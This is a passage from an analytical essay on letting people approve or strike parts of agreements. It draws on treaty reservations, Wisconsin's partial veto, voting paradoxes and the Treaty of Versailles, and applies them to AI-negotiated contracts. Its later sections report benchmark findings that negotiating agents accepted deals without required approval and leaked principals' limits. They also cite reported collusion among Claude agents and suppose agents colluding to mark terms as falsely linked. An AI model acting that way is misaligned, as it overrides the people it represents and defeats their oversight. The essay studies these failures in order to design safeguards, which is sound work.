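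That result is less reassuring than it looks. Neumayer counted reservations together with understandings and declarations, some of which only explain how a government reads the text. Democracies may simply have more lawyers who write such explanations. A government can also take a treaty seriously and still try to avoid its hardest parts.

*Avoiding Obligation*, a study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, argues less generously that reservations to human rights treaties are just attempts to escape obligations where they would have consequences. It explains reservations by how far domestic law already constrains the government and how likely domestic courts are to enforce the treaty. A government whose judges would never rule against it can ratify everything without consequence, whereas one with independent courts has to read the text carefully. This explanation fits Neumayer's finding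 without relying on the flattering interpretation of it. It also means that full ratification by a government without independent courts may be worth less than a democracy's ratification with three reservations.

McKibben and Western (2018) also looked at the position of the executive. They assembled a dataset of reservations to human rights treaties registered with the UN and used event history analysis, which follows states over time to estimate what makes an event, such as ratifying with a reservation, more likely. They found that treaties create different difficulties for executives in different types of state, and that this helps explain how those executives use reservations.

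A state's own characteristics only partly explain its reservations, because most governments that make reservations accept most of the treaty and refuse particular terms. *Reserving Rights* (Zvobgo, Sandholtz and Mulesky 2020) therefore compared individual provisions across ten human rights treaties. It classed a provision as demanding if it created a strong, precise obligation that required action at home. A duty to change the criminal code by a fixed date would be demanding, while a promise to recognize the importance of education would not. States were more likely to make reservations to the demanding provisions.

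This supports the critics to some extent, because governments tend to refuse the terms that would require the most of them. A treaty with many reservations might still be strong if governments refused terms at random, or only where a rule clashed with unusual local conditions.

States later withdraw some of their reservations. *Social Pressure in the International Human Rights Regime* (Zvobgo, 2024) used new data on reservations to nine core treaties and their withdrawal. It found that pressure from other states and from the expert committees that review each party's record led states to withdraw reservations. A reservation can thus be a first step toward full membership, at least where such pressure continues.

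### More members, or deeper commitments?

These studies explain why governments make and withdraw reservations. It is harder to establish whether reservations also widen membership, because nobody can directly observe how many governments would have stayed out without them.

Individual cases give mixed evidence on whether allowing reservations brings more countries into a treaty. The US Senate approved the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights only with reservations attached, so without them the United States would probably still not be a party. Yet the United States has never ratified the conventions on discrimination against women and on the rights of the child, although it could have made reservations to both. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, forbids reservations, and every member of the UN has joined it. It gave developing countries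 more time to comply, the parties later set up a fund to pay those countries' costs, and the protocol restricts trade in the chemicals with countries that haven't joined. Extra time and money can evidently take the place of reservations, and the Trade Facilitation Agreement relies on much the same combination.

Two American law professors argued in 2006 that reservations can also make a treaty more demanding. One of them, Edward Swaine, rejected in *Reserving* the usual assumption that states must choose between more members and deeper commitments. If a reluctant government can opt out of a strict clause, the others can keep that government in the treaty without weakening the clause for everyone. A reservation also shows the other parties which duty a government does not expect to perform, and a government that could have made one but did not gives a firmer sign that it will comply.

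Laurence Helfer's *Not Fully Committed?* treats reservations, like the right to leave a treaty, as a way to manage risk. Governments often cannot predict how burdensome an obligation will be, so they promise more if they can limit their exposure in advance.

A strict treaty that allows reservations can protect more people than a weak one that every government accepts, if few enough governments opt out. Suppose ten countries of similar size are drafting a rule on child labor. All ten would accept a weak version, which protects one unit of children in each country, or ten in total. A strict version protects three units in each country that applies it, but some governments would make a reservation and apply nothing. The strict version protects 21 units if three governments opt out, 12 if six do, and nine if seven do, so in this example it is better as long as no more than six opt out.

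Those who put a treaty's integrity first would answer that opt-outs can multiply, because governments watch one another and each reservation makes the next easier to defend at home. Negotiators may also stop looking for wording that everyone could accept once they know that dissatisfied states can opt out of provisions. The result could be a strict text that binds few of the states it was meant to change. The finding that states are most likely to make reservations to demanding provisions gives this argument some support.

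Pellet and Müller, in *Reservations to Human Rights Treaties*, think both camps argue as if in a religious war. They point out that even the old unanimity rule did not keep texts intact, because a reservation that every party accepted still changed the treaty for the state that made it. Only a complete ban on reservations keeps a text intact, and negotiators are free to write one. When a treaty has no such ban, Pellet and Müller consider the object-and-purpose test a fair compromise, because it protects the essential part of the treaty and lets more states join.

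Swaine and Helfer have the better argument when negotiators expect a few holdouts on a clause most governments want. The argument from integrity is stronger when most governments dislike the clause and hope others will carry it out. None of the statistical studies measures how often each situation arises.

### Why this evidence may not carry over to bargains

In the child labor example, one government's reservation barely harms the others. The children it leaves unprotected are its own, and the other nine countries protect as many as before. Human rights treaties resemble this example more than they resemble the bakery's contract, where the café bears the loss if the bakery strikes the early delivery term. Giving up some terms to gain members can be worthwhile when each member's performance has value on its own, but it is much less attractive when each term was agreed to in exchange for another.

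The Human Rights Committee drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same difference. In a passage Pellet and Müller quote, it said that treaties that are "mere exchanges of obligations" leave states free to set aside general rules of international law between themselves, but that human rights treaties do not, because they exist for the benefit of individuals. Pellet and Müller reply that human rights treaties also depend on states' consent, and that the Committee gave no legal reason for treating them differently.

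The Committee was asking who has the right to release a party from a duty. The café may release the bakery from early delivery because the bakery owes that duty to the café alone. But a change the bakery imposes can still harm the café, even if the café had the power to agree to it. Reservations to an exchange are acceptable in principle, but they are dangerous unless the other side has a real opportunity to refuse them.

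The finding about demanding provisions is more worrying in a bargain than in a human rights treaty, because a precise and demanding promise is often what the other side made a concession to get. If firms and individuals behave as governments do, they will use a right of partial approval to reject early delivery and prompt payment, and rarely to reject the bakery's website listing. The pressure that leads states to withdraw reservations would also be weak or absent, because no expert committee reviews supplier contracts and a business that has struck out a term may never deal with the same partner again.

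Some evidence comes from trade, where governments do bargain. In *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (2008), Jeffrey Kucik and Eric Reinhardt examined the right of WTO members to impose antidumping duties. Only countries with their own antidumping laws and procedures can readily use this right. These countries were significantly more likely to join the WTO, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs, and charged lower tariffs in practice.

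This suggests that flexibility can support deeper commitments even in an exchange, but the flexibility here was limited. A government cannot impose antidumping duties simply because it regrets a tariff cut. It has to investigate, find both dumping and injury, and accept that the exporting country may challenge the result. The other members also knew about this option when they made their own concessions, so they could account for it in their offers. When a principal strikes a term from a finished contract, the other side has had no chance to do this.

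## Whether approving parts gives people a real choice

Partial approval might be worth some damage to bargains if it gave people a choice they would otherwise lack. A principal has a real choice about an agreement when three conditions hold:

- The principal could live with more than one of the options. A tenant who must sign a lease or sleep in a car has only one.
- Each option would take effect if the principal picked it. An employee who strikes out a clause has usually just made a counter-offer, which the employer can refuse.
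- The decision changes what the principal ends up with. xAI refused two chapters of the EU's code of practice but still owes the legal duties that those chapters cover.

A yes-or-no vote on a whole agreement often leaves people with only one option they could live with, because the no-deal outcome is so bad. Partial approval is supposed to help, and the argument for it depends on five claims:

1. When people can only accept or reject a whole proposal, whoever writes it can push it to the edge of what they will tolerate.
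2. Letting people approve terms separately takes this power away.
3. The terms they approve separately add up to an agreement they want.
4. Refusing a term only removes something from the agreement.
5. The other side would offer the same terms whether or not people could refuse some of them.

### The power to write the proposal

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models local votes on public budgets. An agenda setter, such as a school superintendent, proposes a spending level. If voters reject it, spending reverts to an amount set by law. The setter wants the largest budget possible, knows what voters want, and faces no rival proposal.

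Suppose the voter in the middle wants the town to spend $10 million on schools, and dislikes overspending as much as underspending. If voters reject the superintendent's proposal, the budget will be $4 million, which is $6 million less than this voter wants. The voter will therefore accept a budget up to $6 million too high, so the superintendent can ask for $16 million and get it.

| Budget if voters say no | Largest budget that voters will approve |
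|---|---|
| $0 | $20 million |
| $4 million | $16 million |
| $8 million | $12 million |
| $10 million | $10 million |

The middle voter votes for $16 million but is no happier with it than with $4 million. Romer and Rosenthal conclude that a worse fallback gives the setter a stronger threat. In another example, a highway department asks voters to pay for replacing a bridge, and the worse the old bridge is, the more the department can spend on the new one. They also find that most voters can be better off if the setter may raise some tax without asking them, because this improves the fallback.

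They proposed testing the model in Oregon, where the amount a school district could raise without a vote depended on its spending in 1916. Districts that had spent little that year had a very low fallback, often zero, so the model predicted that they would later spend more than similar districts. The test was still under way in 1978.

The model fits AI negotiation in one worrying respect, because the setter has to know what voters will tolerate, and an agent that has interviewed its principal knows this about the principal. If the other side can work it out too, it can offer terms the principal would only just accept. But two agents write an agreement together, and each seeks terms that favor its own principal. A principal ends up with barely acceptable terms only if the other side has most of the bargaining power, or if the principal's own agent puts closing deals ahead of getting good terms.

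### Who decides what counts as a part

If a superintendent asks a town for $10 million for teaching and $6 million for a stadium as separate items, voting on parts lets voters approve the teaching and refuse the stadium. But the superintendent writes the list, and could put half the teaching money and half the stadium money in each item. An employer could likewise put the salary and a ban on working for competitors in a single clause, so that the employee couldn't strike the ban without also striking the salary.

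Voting in steps can even strengthen the setter. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, modeled a legislature in which the setter makes a series of proposals, adapting each one to what earlier votes have left in force. Although the voters are sophisticated and the setter cannot commit to future proposals, she gets her favorite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the starting point. The result requires a condition on preferences that holds in many settings, including dividing a sum of money.

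*Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration* (Diermeier and Fong, 2008) has a more reassuring result. In their model, the setter can also return with new proposals, but a majority of the other legislators have reason to protect one another's benefits, because doing so protects their own bargaining positions later. This limits how much the setter gains from the power to propose.

Both models concern groups. A single principal is safer because nobody can outvote them, but their position can still weaken if each approval takes effect immediately. An employee who approves a start date and resigns from their old job has a worse fallback when the salary is negotiated. Approving parts therefore weakens the setter only if someone other than the setter decides what the parts are and no part takes effect until the principal has decided on all of them.

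### Combinations that nobody voted for

Suppose a factory's agent and a town's agent negotiate a settlement with three terms, and the residents vote on each term separately. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker describe a paradox that can arise with as few as three voters. Their example uses elections for president, senator and representative, but the same arithmetic applies to the settlement's three terms.

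| | Night shifts | New truck road | Second chimney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident A | Yes | Yes | No |
| Resident B | Yes | No | Yes |
| Resident C | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 |

The town accepts all three terms, although no resident voted for all three. Brams and colleagues construct a 13-voter election in which, of the eight possible combinations, only the winning one gets no votes.

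This result isn't necessarily bad. If each resident mildly dislikes one term, they may all be content with the full settlement. Problems arise when a person's view of one term depends on what happens to the others. If each resident thinks the town can tolerate any two of these nuisances but not three, the vote has produced the outcome everyone likes least.

*Trouble in Direct Democracy*, a textbook chapter, describes the opposite case, in which every proposal fails. A college with too few parking spaces asks students whether to double the price of permits and whether to build a garage. Dave most wants only the higher price, Mike wants only the garage, and Pete wants neither. Each proposal loses by two votes to one, so the college does nothing, which both Dave and Mike rank last. According to the chapter, separate votes will select any combination that would beat every other in a head-to-head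 vote, provided that no voter's view of any proposal, or group of proposals, depends on the outcome of the rest.

*How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?*, by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, gives a reason to expect voters' views on one proposal to be linked to the outcome of another. For example, a voter might support longer prison sentences only if the state also builds more prisons. With two proposals, a person can rank the four possible outcomes in 24 ways, and the person's view of each proposal is independent of the other in only eight of them. With three proposals, views are independent in only 384 of 40,320 rankings, or less than 1%. These are counts of possible rankings and do not measure how many real voters have linked views.

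Brams and colleagues also studied the real votes that about 1.8 million people in Los Angeles County cast on 28 statewide propositions in 1990. None of these voters chose the combination that won there, which is hardly surprising with more than 268 million possible combinations. The result for three environmental bond issues on the same ballot is more informative. The county's voters passed two and rejected one, a combination that fewer than 6% had chosen, while 26% had voted for all three and 25% against all three.

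Only 18% of House members voted for both President Clinton's 1993 budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement, yet both passed. Few people would call that a failure of democracy. Clinton built a different majority for each, and the House did not need to treat them as a package.

Changing how people vote helps only partly. Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, found that voting on issues one after another, or letting voters trade votes, rules out an outcome that everyone ranks last. But *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue* shows that voting in sequence can still select an outcome that everyone likes less than almost every other outcome. Reordering the issues cannot completely prevent this.

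A single principal who sees the whole contract avoids most of these problems by deciding on all the terms together. A similar problem arises when two parties remove terms separately, as when the café and the bakery each remove one and lose the whole trade.

### The Senate and the Treaty of Versailles

A group that can edit an agreement may split over the edits. After the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson brought home the Treaty of Versailles, which included the charter of the League of Nations. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge thought it gave the League too much power over the United States and drafted 14 reservations. According to Macmillan's *The Fight for the Treaty*, Wilson said the reservations cut "the very heart out of the treaty". He told Democratic senators to oppose them. A third group, the "irreconcilables", opposed the treaty in any form.

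*Senate Rejects Treaty of Versailles for Second and Final Time* describes how these groups combined to defeat both versions on the same day.

| Date | Version | For | Against | Who voted against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 19, 1919 | With Lodge's reservations | 39 | 55 | Wilson's supporters and the irreconcilables |
| November 19, 1919 | Without reservations | 38 | 53 | Lodge's Republicans and the irreconcilables |
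| March 19, 1920 | With reservations | 49 | 35 | Democrats loyal to Wilson and the irreconcilables |

Most senators voted for one version of the treaty or the other in November, but neither came near the two-thirds majority it needed. In March some Democrats broke with Wilson, and the treaty fell seven votes short, even though 14 more senators voted for it than against it. The New York Times' *Senate Defeats Versailles Peace Treaty with a Vote of 49 to 35* (1920) reported the result the next day. The United States never joined the League.

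The voting rules made a split more likely. A reservation needed only a simple majority, while the treaty as a whole needed two-thirds, so a majority could attach conditions that lost the treaty votes it needed for final approval. For example, senators voted 50 to 35 to make the United States the sole judge of whether it had met its obligations before leaving the League (Voteview, *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 75*). The Senate had also voted 48 to 40 to make ratification depend on at least three of the four main Allies accepting its reservations (Voteview, *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 70*), so even a two-thirds vote might not have been enough to ratify the treaty.

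Still, the power to add reservations probably did not defeat the treaty by itself. The version without them got only 38 votes, and the version with them came much closer to passing in March 1920 than the original ever did. George Washington had accepted the Senate's change to the Jay Treaty, whereas Wilson told his supporters to vote against Lodge's reservations. Partial approval can win over people who would otherwise vote no, but only if those who like the original prefer the edited version to nothing and vote for it.

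### Deletions that create new terms

Most American states let the governor veto individual items in a spending bill and sign the rest. According to the Associated Press (2025), most governors can only remove or reduce spending amounts. Wisconsin is the only state where the governor can strike words, numbers and punctuation to create a new meaning.

In 2023 Wisconsin's legislature passed a bill raising the limit on what school districts could collect by $325 per pupil in each of two years, "the 2023–24 school year and the 2024–25 school year". Governor Tony Evers struck out words and digits to leave "2023–2425", so that the limit would rise by $325 per pupil every year for 402 years. The state senate voted to override the veto, but the assembly did not vote.

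Two taxpayers sued, arguing that 402 years cannot be a part of two years. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the veto 4–3 in *Jeffery A. LeMieux v. Tony Evers* (2025). Under the state's older cases, what a governor approves counts as "part" of a spending bill if the remaining words form a "complete, entire, and workable law" related to the original. Governors may not delete letters to make new words, but the majority held that this rule does not cover digits. Justice Brian Hagedorn objected in dissent that the court was treating bills as a set of "alphanumeric ingredients".

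Earlier governors had used the partial veto in similar ways. One bill let taxpayers give a dollar of their own money to a public campaign fund, and a partial veto changed it so that they could make the state pay the dollar instead. Governor Scott Walker turned a one-year moratorium on certain school referendums into a 1,000-year one (Redman 2026, *Wisconsin voters pass two of three constitutional amendments*). In November 2026, 51% of voters approved an amendment that stops governors from using the partial veto to introduce taxes or fees, but it apparently would not stop another veto like Walker's.

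The same trick works in a contract. If the agreement between the café and the bakery says "The café pays on delivery, not after sixty days", the café can strike "on delivery, not" and get its sixty days of credit back. Letting parties strike only whole terms would prevent this, and Wisconsin legislators have proposed a similar rule for the governor. But striking a whole term can also increase what someone owes. If the bakery's liability for late bread is capped at $200 and the café strikes the cap, the bakery may owe far more.

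Wisconsin's test, like the first condition in article 44 of the Vienna Convention, requires the remaining text to be workable. Unlike the article, it does not protect a party that gave something up for the removed term. A deletion can therefore leave a workable text that one side would not have accepted.

### What item vetoes did to spending

Supporters of the item veto hoped it would cut waste. *The Item Veto* quotes President Ronald Reagan, who asked Congress in 1988 for the power that 43 governors had to "pare away the waste" in spending bills. Governors' vetoes therefore offer a rare chance to see the long-term effects of a right to refuse parts of a bill.

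Most of the evidence does not support Reagan's side. Holtz-Eakin, in *The Line Item Veto and Public Sector Budgets*, found that item vetoes did not change the size of state budgets in the long run, but that governors with political reasons to use the veto changed spending and revenue considerably in the short run. Thirty years later, *Politics, partisanship and the power to veto* (2018) found that the item veto had very little influence, if any, on governors' ability to shape state budgets.

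Other estimates are larger. The Independent Institute's *How States Can Control Their Spending* cites work by Mitchell and Tuszynski that links the ordinary item veto to $100 less spending per person, in 2008 dollars, and the item-reduction veto, which lets the governor lower an amount instead of deleting it, to $451 less. States with different vetoes may differ in other ways, so the veto may not have caused the whole gap. But the comparison suggests that a power to adjust a term may achieve more than a power to delete it.

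Total spending is also an incomplete measure, because a governor could win many disputes over a bill's wording without changing the total. According to *Gubernatorial Use of the Item Veto for Narrative Deletion*, governors sometimes, and perhaps often, use the item veto to remove wording, such as conditions on how an agency may spend its money.

### When the other side expects deletions

If legislators expect the governor to cut their projects, they can ask for more than they want or write the bill so that the governor cannot cut them. This could explain why the governor's power to cut projects, though strong on paper, has had so little effect on budgets, but the spending studies don't establish it. The same objection applies to contracts, because a party that expects deletions will change its offer.

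Suppose an employer would pay $60,000 with a clause against working for competitors, or $55,000 without it. One applicant would give up $3,000 to be free of the clause, so the first contract is worth $57,000 to them. If every applicant has the right to strike the clause after signing, the employer will offer only $55,000, and this applicant loses $2,000. Another applicant would give up $8,000 to be free of the clause, so they prefer $55,000 without it, but their agent could have negotiated that contract without the right to strike the clause.

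The employer could also pad the draft, for example with a ban on all outside work, expecting applicants to remove the ban and leave the clause the employer cares about. The employer would then have the contract it wanted from the start, even though the applicants had used their right to reject parts of it.

Wisconsin provides direct evidence of a legislature drafting bills to avoid a veto. The governor can partially veto only bills that appropriate money. In 2023 the legislature set aside $50 million for a literacy program in the budget, then passed separate bills to create the program and the accounts that would pay for it. The bill creating the accounts put $0 in them. Governor Evers partially vetoed that bill, and in 2025 the state supreme court unanimously held that he could not.

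*Developments in the Governor's Partial Veto Authority* (McCarthy, 2025) concludes that the legislature can protect a bill from a partial veto by leaving the money out of it. News From The States reports that lawmakers were passing bills without funding during the next budget process, and that after the ruling Evers urged them to release the nearly $50 million for literacy. The power to approve parts of a bill had given lawmakers a reason to separate a program from its funding, which makes things harder for people who need both.

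A legislature has lawyers and deals with the same governor for years, so it has good reason to adapt. A large company has similar advantages over its customers. It can rewrite its standard contract once and use the new version with everyone, while each customer sees only one draft.

### When refusing the whole costs too much

The anticipation objection is a good reason to doubt that people would get the same offers if they could strike parts of an agreement. It is a weaker argument for yes-or-no votes, because the other side also adjusts its offers to what voters will accept in those. The superintendent, for example, asked for $16 million because that was the most voters would accept.

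A lower offer may also be a fair price for flexibility. Airlines charge more for refundable tickets, and some travelers buy them. If applicants could choose between $60,000 without the right to strike the clause and $55,000 with it, nobody would be worse off. The harm in the example came from giving everyone the right whether they wanted it or not.

A more serious reply is that when people can refuse only the whole agreement, refusing may harm them too much for them ever to do it. Suppose a family has to leave its apartment by the end of the month and finds only one other place it can afford. The rent is fair, but the lease lets the landlord enter at any time without notice. If the family refuses the lease, it has nowhere to live. The landlord knows this, so the family's right to refuse does little to restrain him. If the family could strike the clause and still rent the new place, the landlord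 would have to take its wishes about the clause seriously.

The landlord might respond by raising the rent, just as the employer lowered the salary. But if the law caps the rent, or the family already pays all it can, he cannot easily recover what the clause was worth to him. A right to strike clauses therefore helps people most where prices cannot adjust.

The landlord could instead look for a tenant who will promise not to strike anything. The right would protect the family only if the law gave it to every tenant and did not let them sign it away. It would then work much like a ban on such clauses, which legislators often use against terms they consider abusive. Tenants could also no longer give up the right in return for lower rent.

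Improving the fallback avoids these problems. In the school example, raising the fallback from $4 million to $8 million lowers the largest budget voters will approve from $16 million to $12 million, without anyone voting on parts. A second apartment or a month's extension of the old lease would let the family credibly threaten to refuse the whole lease, and the traded terms would stay together. An AI agent could help by finding rival offers with little effort. But in a town with one vacant apartment, it would have no rival offer to find, and striking the worst clause may be the only refusal the family can risk.

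## Ways for humans to approve parts of an AI-negotiated agreement

A designer of AI negotiating agents has at least five options when a principal dislikes one term of a finished agreement. Most of these are inferences from treaty practice, not published proposals for AI agents.

| Procedure | What the principal can do | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Free striking | Delete any term and keep the rest | Inference from treaty reservations |
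| Approval of the whole | Accept everything or nothing | Package treaties and fast-track votes |
| Schedule of linked terms | Delete a term along with any terms that both sides' agents marked beforehand as linked to it | Inference from the Swiss guillotine clause and article 44 |
| Refusal with a response | Refuse a term, after which the other side drops linked terms or the agents renegotiate | Inference from counter-exclusions and amended two-party treaties |
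| Menu of packages | Choose one of several complete agreements | Research on offers between human negotiators, extended by inference to an agent's own principal |

### When the agent has misjudged a term

In the original bakery example, prompt payment and early delivery each cost the side promising it 50 and were worth 100 to the other side, so each side gained 50. Suppose the bakery's agent wrongly assumed that the regular driver could start earlier. The bakery would have to hire a second driver, which would raise its cost of early delivery to 120. It would then lose 20 by approving the deal, while the café would still gain 50.

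Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) suggests that agents will often misjudge what their principals want. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for five minutes about what they like to read, and sent an agent to trade for them. They also ranked ten books themselves. The agents' rankings matched theirs on 61% of pairs, compared with about half for random guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented.

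The bakery's owner, who knows about the driver, could respond to the draft in several ways.

| What happens to the deal | Bakery | Café | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bakery approves it unchanged | −20 | 50 | 30 |
| The bakery strikes early delivery alone | 100 | −50 | 50 |
| The bakery refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The bakery pays the café 75 instead of delivering early | 25 | 25 | 50 |

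Early delivery now costs the bakery more than it is worth to the café, so the two sides together do best without it. The deal should still include prompt payment, which is worth 100 to the bakery and costs the café only 50. If the bakery pays the café between 50 and 100 in place of early delivery, both sides are better off than with no deal. The café more than recovers the cost of paying promptly, and the bakery pays less than prompt payment is worth to it.

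The café gets less than the 50 it expected, but it could not have kept that gain while the bakery was free to walk away. If the agreement had already bound the bakery, the café could have insisted on its 50 and asked for at least 100. The bakery would have paid up to 120, the cost of performing the term, to avoid performing it. The same mistake is therefore much more expensive to fix once the agreement is binding.

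### Striking one term or refusing everything

Free striking leaves the café at −50 unless the café also strikes prompt payment, and then the whole trade collapses as in the original example. The bakery has a good reason to refuse early delivery this time, but free striking does not distinguish it from a bakery that just wants prompt payment without giving anything in return.

If the owner can only accept or reject the whole deal, the café avoids that loss. When the owner rejects it, both sides get 0 and lose the 50 they could have shared by keeping prompt payment. That is still better for the bakery than a deal that costs it 20. But the owner has to notice the mistake, and an agent that estimates the cost of early delivery at 50 has no basis for flagging it.

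### Asking the principal before the deal is finished

An agent could instead ask for approval during the negotiation, while it can still trade one term for another. Congress similarly influenced the trade agreements it approved in 1979 while they were still being negotiated.

Zhao and Li (2025), in *GAIA*, propose approval gates for AI agents that negotiate between businesses. In their example, a manufacturer's agent may ask suppliers questions, summarize options and draft non-binding proposals, but it may not agree to prices, volumes or exclusivity without approval. Software checks each draft message before it goes out. If company policy calls for payment after sixty days and the agent drafts a message accepting thirty, the software holds the message and prompts the human.

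The agent also has to fill in enough of a checklist before it starts bargaining. In a staffing example with six required facts, it might need to know at least 70% of them, so an agent that knows only four (67%) has to ask another question. Zhao and Li specify how the system should work but leave testing it to later research.

Their checklist mostly covers facts about the other side, so it might not reveal the bakery's mistake about its own driver. A similar checklist for the principal could include questions about who would carry out each promise and what else that person has to do. Answering them would take the owner a few minutes, much less time than reading several drafts of a contract.

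*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested whether agents respect limits like these. The benchmark covers 1,764 scenarios, including refunds, medical bills and rent. A simulated principal lets the agent accept good offers without asking, requires it to ask about middling ones, and forbids it to accept anything worse. In 30% of the situations, the principal tightens the limit partway through.

Across 17 open-weight models, agents accepted a deal or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2% to 23% of episodes, depending on the model. Of all the agreements they reached, 48% breached at least one duty to the principal, such as keeping a confidence. Liu ran the models with little or no explicit reasoning, so stronger systems may do better. But neither better instructions nor a guard written in code improved results much on the one model they were tested on.

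Telling an agent to ask its principal before agreeing is therefore weak protection by itself. It would be safer to also notify the other side that the principal must approve, and to give the agent no means of signing.

### Marking linked terms in advance

Both sides' agents could also attach a schedule to the draft, showing which terms can be approved separately and which must be accepted or rejected together. For the bakery and the café, the schedule would mark the website listing as separate. It would link prompt payment to early delivery, and early delivery to the key that the driver needs.

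If the bakery then strikes early delivery, prompt payment is removed too, so neither side gains or loses from the trade. The website listing stays in the agreement and is worth 10 to the café. In a contract with forty clauses, keeping everything outside the disputed trade could be worth a great deal. But under a simple schedule, the two sides still lose the 50 they could have shared by keeping prompt payment.

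The agents need a way to find which issues are linked. Robu and Klein (2025), in *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes*, study negotiations in which the value of one issue depends on what the parties decide about others. They draw each issue as a point and connect two points with a line if the issues affect each other's value. Software then looks for a few issues that, once settled, split the rest into independent groups.

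This makes good deals much easier to find. With 100 yes-or-no issues, a mediator would have to compare about 10³⁰ possible deals. If six connecting issues divide the others into five groups of about 20, it has to check only about 335 million combinations, because it can work out the best choice for each group separately. Robu and Klein also compare two ways for the mediator to learn what people want. It can ask what a package is worth to them, or which of two packages they prefer. The second question is probably easier for a café owner, who may know that a key is better than a later delivery without being able to put a number on either.

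However, such a map shows which terms depend on others, but not which were traded for each other. It would connect early delivery to the key but not to prompt payment. A schedule based on this map alone would expose the café to the same loss as allowing terms to be struck freely.

A mediator could solve this by attaching a payment to each independent group so that both sides gain from every group. Payments of 75 each way would have made the original trade safe to split in this way. When the bakery's owner learns that early delivery costs 120, the bakery refuses early delivery and the key, gives up the 75 the café would have paid for them, and still pays the café 75 for prompt payment. Each side then gains 25, the same as if they had negotiated a payment of 75, but neither has to reopen the deal.

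This version of the schedule is an inference that combines Robu and Klein's groups with the separate prices discussed earlier. It seems to be the best form of partial approval when a mediator can find such prices, but the parties will often prevent that by exaggerating. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) surveys how successive trading technologies have dealt with private information and concludes that the impossibility results persist and "only their cost moves". AI agents may make good prices easier to find, but they cannot guarantee that the parties will report their values honestly.

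### False claims that terms are linked

An agent has a reason to mark a term as linked to others even when it isn't, because the link makes the term harder to reject. Suppose an employer would pay the same salary with or without a ban on outside work. If its agent marks the ban as linked to the salary, an applicant who strikes the ban loses the salary too. The agent could also link the ban to the pension and the holiday allowance, so that the applicant would have to refuse nearly everything to reject the ban.

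Requiring both agents to agree on every link would also allow abuse. The applicant's agent could deny a real link so that its principal could later delete a term the employer had made a concession to get.

A platform could require agents to mark links when they make an offer, before either principal has objected. The employer's agent would then have to choose which terms to protect without knowing which one the applicant dislikes. A platform could also limit the number of links, or require an agent that marks one to name a price for releasing the other side from it. An inflated price would still protect the term, but the applicant could see how much the employer claims the ban is worth and look for an employer that asks less.

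Competition between agents could make the problem worse. Madmon and Tennenholtz's *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* gives an example in which two parties choose the agents that will bargain for them. Both would do better with strong models and no market-price tool, but each has an incentive to pick a cheap model, and one also gains by adding the tool. They end up with payoffs of 3.90 each instead of 3.91 and 4.23. False links could spread in the same way. If each principal prefers an agent that shields its own terms, everyone could end up with contracts that nobody can adjust. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest that platforms could restrict which tools agents may use, and a limit on links would be a similar restriction.

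The two agents might also share an interest in stopping their principals from rejecting parts of the deal, especially if their makers reward them for closing deals. They could then mark every term as linked. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion among groups of Claude agents in experiments. It does not test schedules of linked terms, but the collusion is a reason to have the principals, or a separate system that gains nothing from the deal, check the links.

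### Refusing a term and renegotiating

The parties could leave links out of the draft and deal with them only when someone strikes a term. With automatic counter-exclusion, the café would no longer have to pay promptly once the bakery struck early delivery. That threat deters striking in the original example, but here the bakery strikes the term anyway, since 0 is better than −20. Counter-exclusion protects the café from a loss, but the gain from prompt payment is still lost.

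Renegotiation can recover it. The bakery's agent tells the café's agent that its principal refuses early delivery, and offers a payment instead. The agents might also find a better option than a payment. If the regular driver can reach the café at half past six for a cost of 50, and delivery at that hour is worth 90 to the café, the bakery gains 50 and the café gains 40. The total is 90, compared with 50 if the bakery pays to drop early delivery altogether.

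Reopening a treaty can take years, as it did with the 1850 convention between the United States and Switzerland, but AI agents can reopen a contract in seconds. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) studied a trading game in which automated agents settled almost instantly and cost little per negotiation compared with people. If a bakery refused part of an AI-negotiated contract, renegotiating it might therefore take almost no time or money.

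This reply is persuasive about the agents' own time, but it holds only if the café has not yet acted on the draft. If the café has already cancelled its old supplier, even a short delay weakens its position. Renegotiating must also take little of the principals' time, because the café's owner has to approve the revised deal. The agents can reduce that work by showing only what changed and how the change affects each side, but they cannot remove it.

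The bakery's agent must also learn why the owner refused. If it hears only "no early delivery", it may offer to deliver at half past five. It must also keep the owner's limit secret. If the café's agent finds out that the bakery would pay up to 100, it can ask for 100 and leave the bakery with no gain from the deal. In Liu's benchmark, models revealed their principal's limit in 2% to 80% of episodes. When a simple rule-based agent added one sentence stating its limit, its average share of the available gain fell from 70% to zero.

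Finally, refusing a term must not be an easy way to demand more. Suppose early delivery costs the bakery 50, as its agent first thought, but the owner claims it costs 120 and asks for a surcharge of 40 to keep the term. The café would rather pay than lose a deal worth 50 to it, so the bakery would gain 90 and the café 10. If this worked regularly, agents would hold back concessions in the first round to have something left to concede in the second.

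One safeguard is a rule that a principal who refuses a term must give it up and cannot use the refusal to charge more for it. The café would accept no less than 50 for losing early delivery, so if early delivery really cost the bakery 50, the bakery would gain nothing by bluffing. If it really cost 120, the bakery could still pay the café 75 and come out ahead. The safeguard is imperfect, because if the real cost were 60, the bakery could save a little by paying 55, while the café's gain would fall from 50 to 5.

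Liang and Xu note that automation lets firms bargain with suppliers that were too small to negotiate with individually, so both gains and systematic errors can spread across many contracts. If a bakery's agent misjudges the cost of early delivery in 500 contracts, the owner needs a way to refuse that term in all of them at once.

### When many parties have to approve

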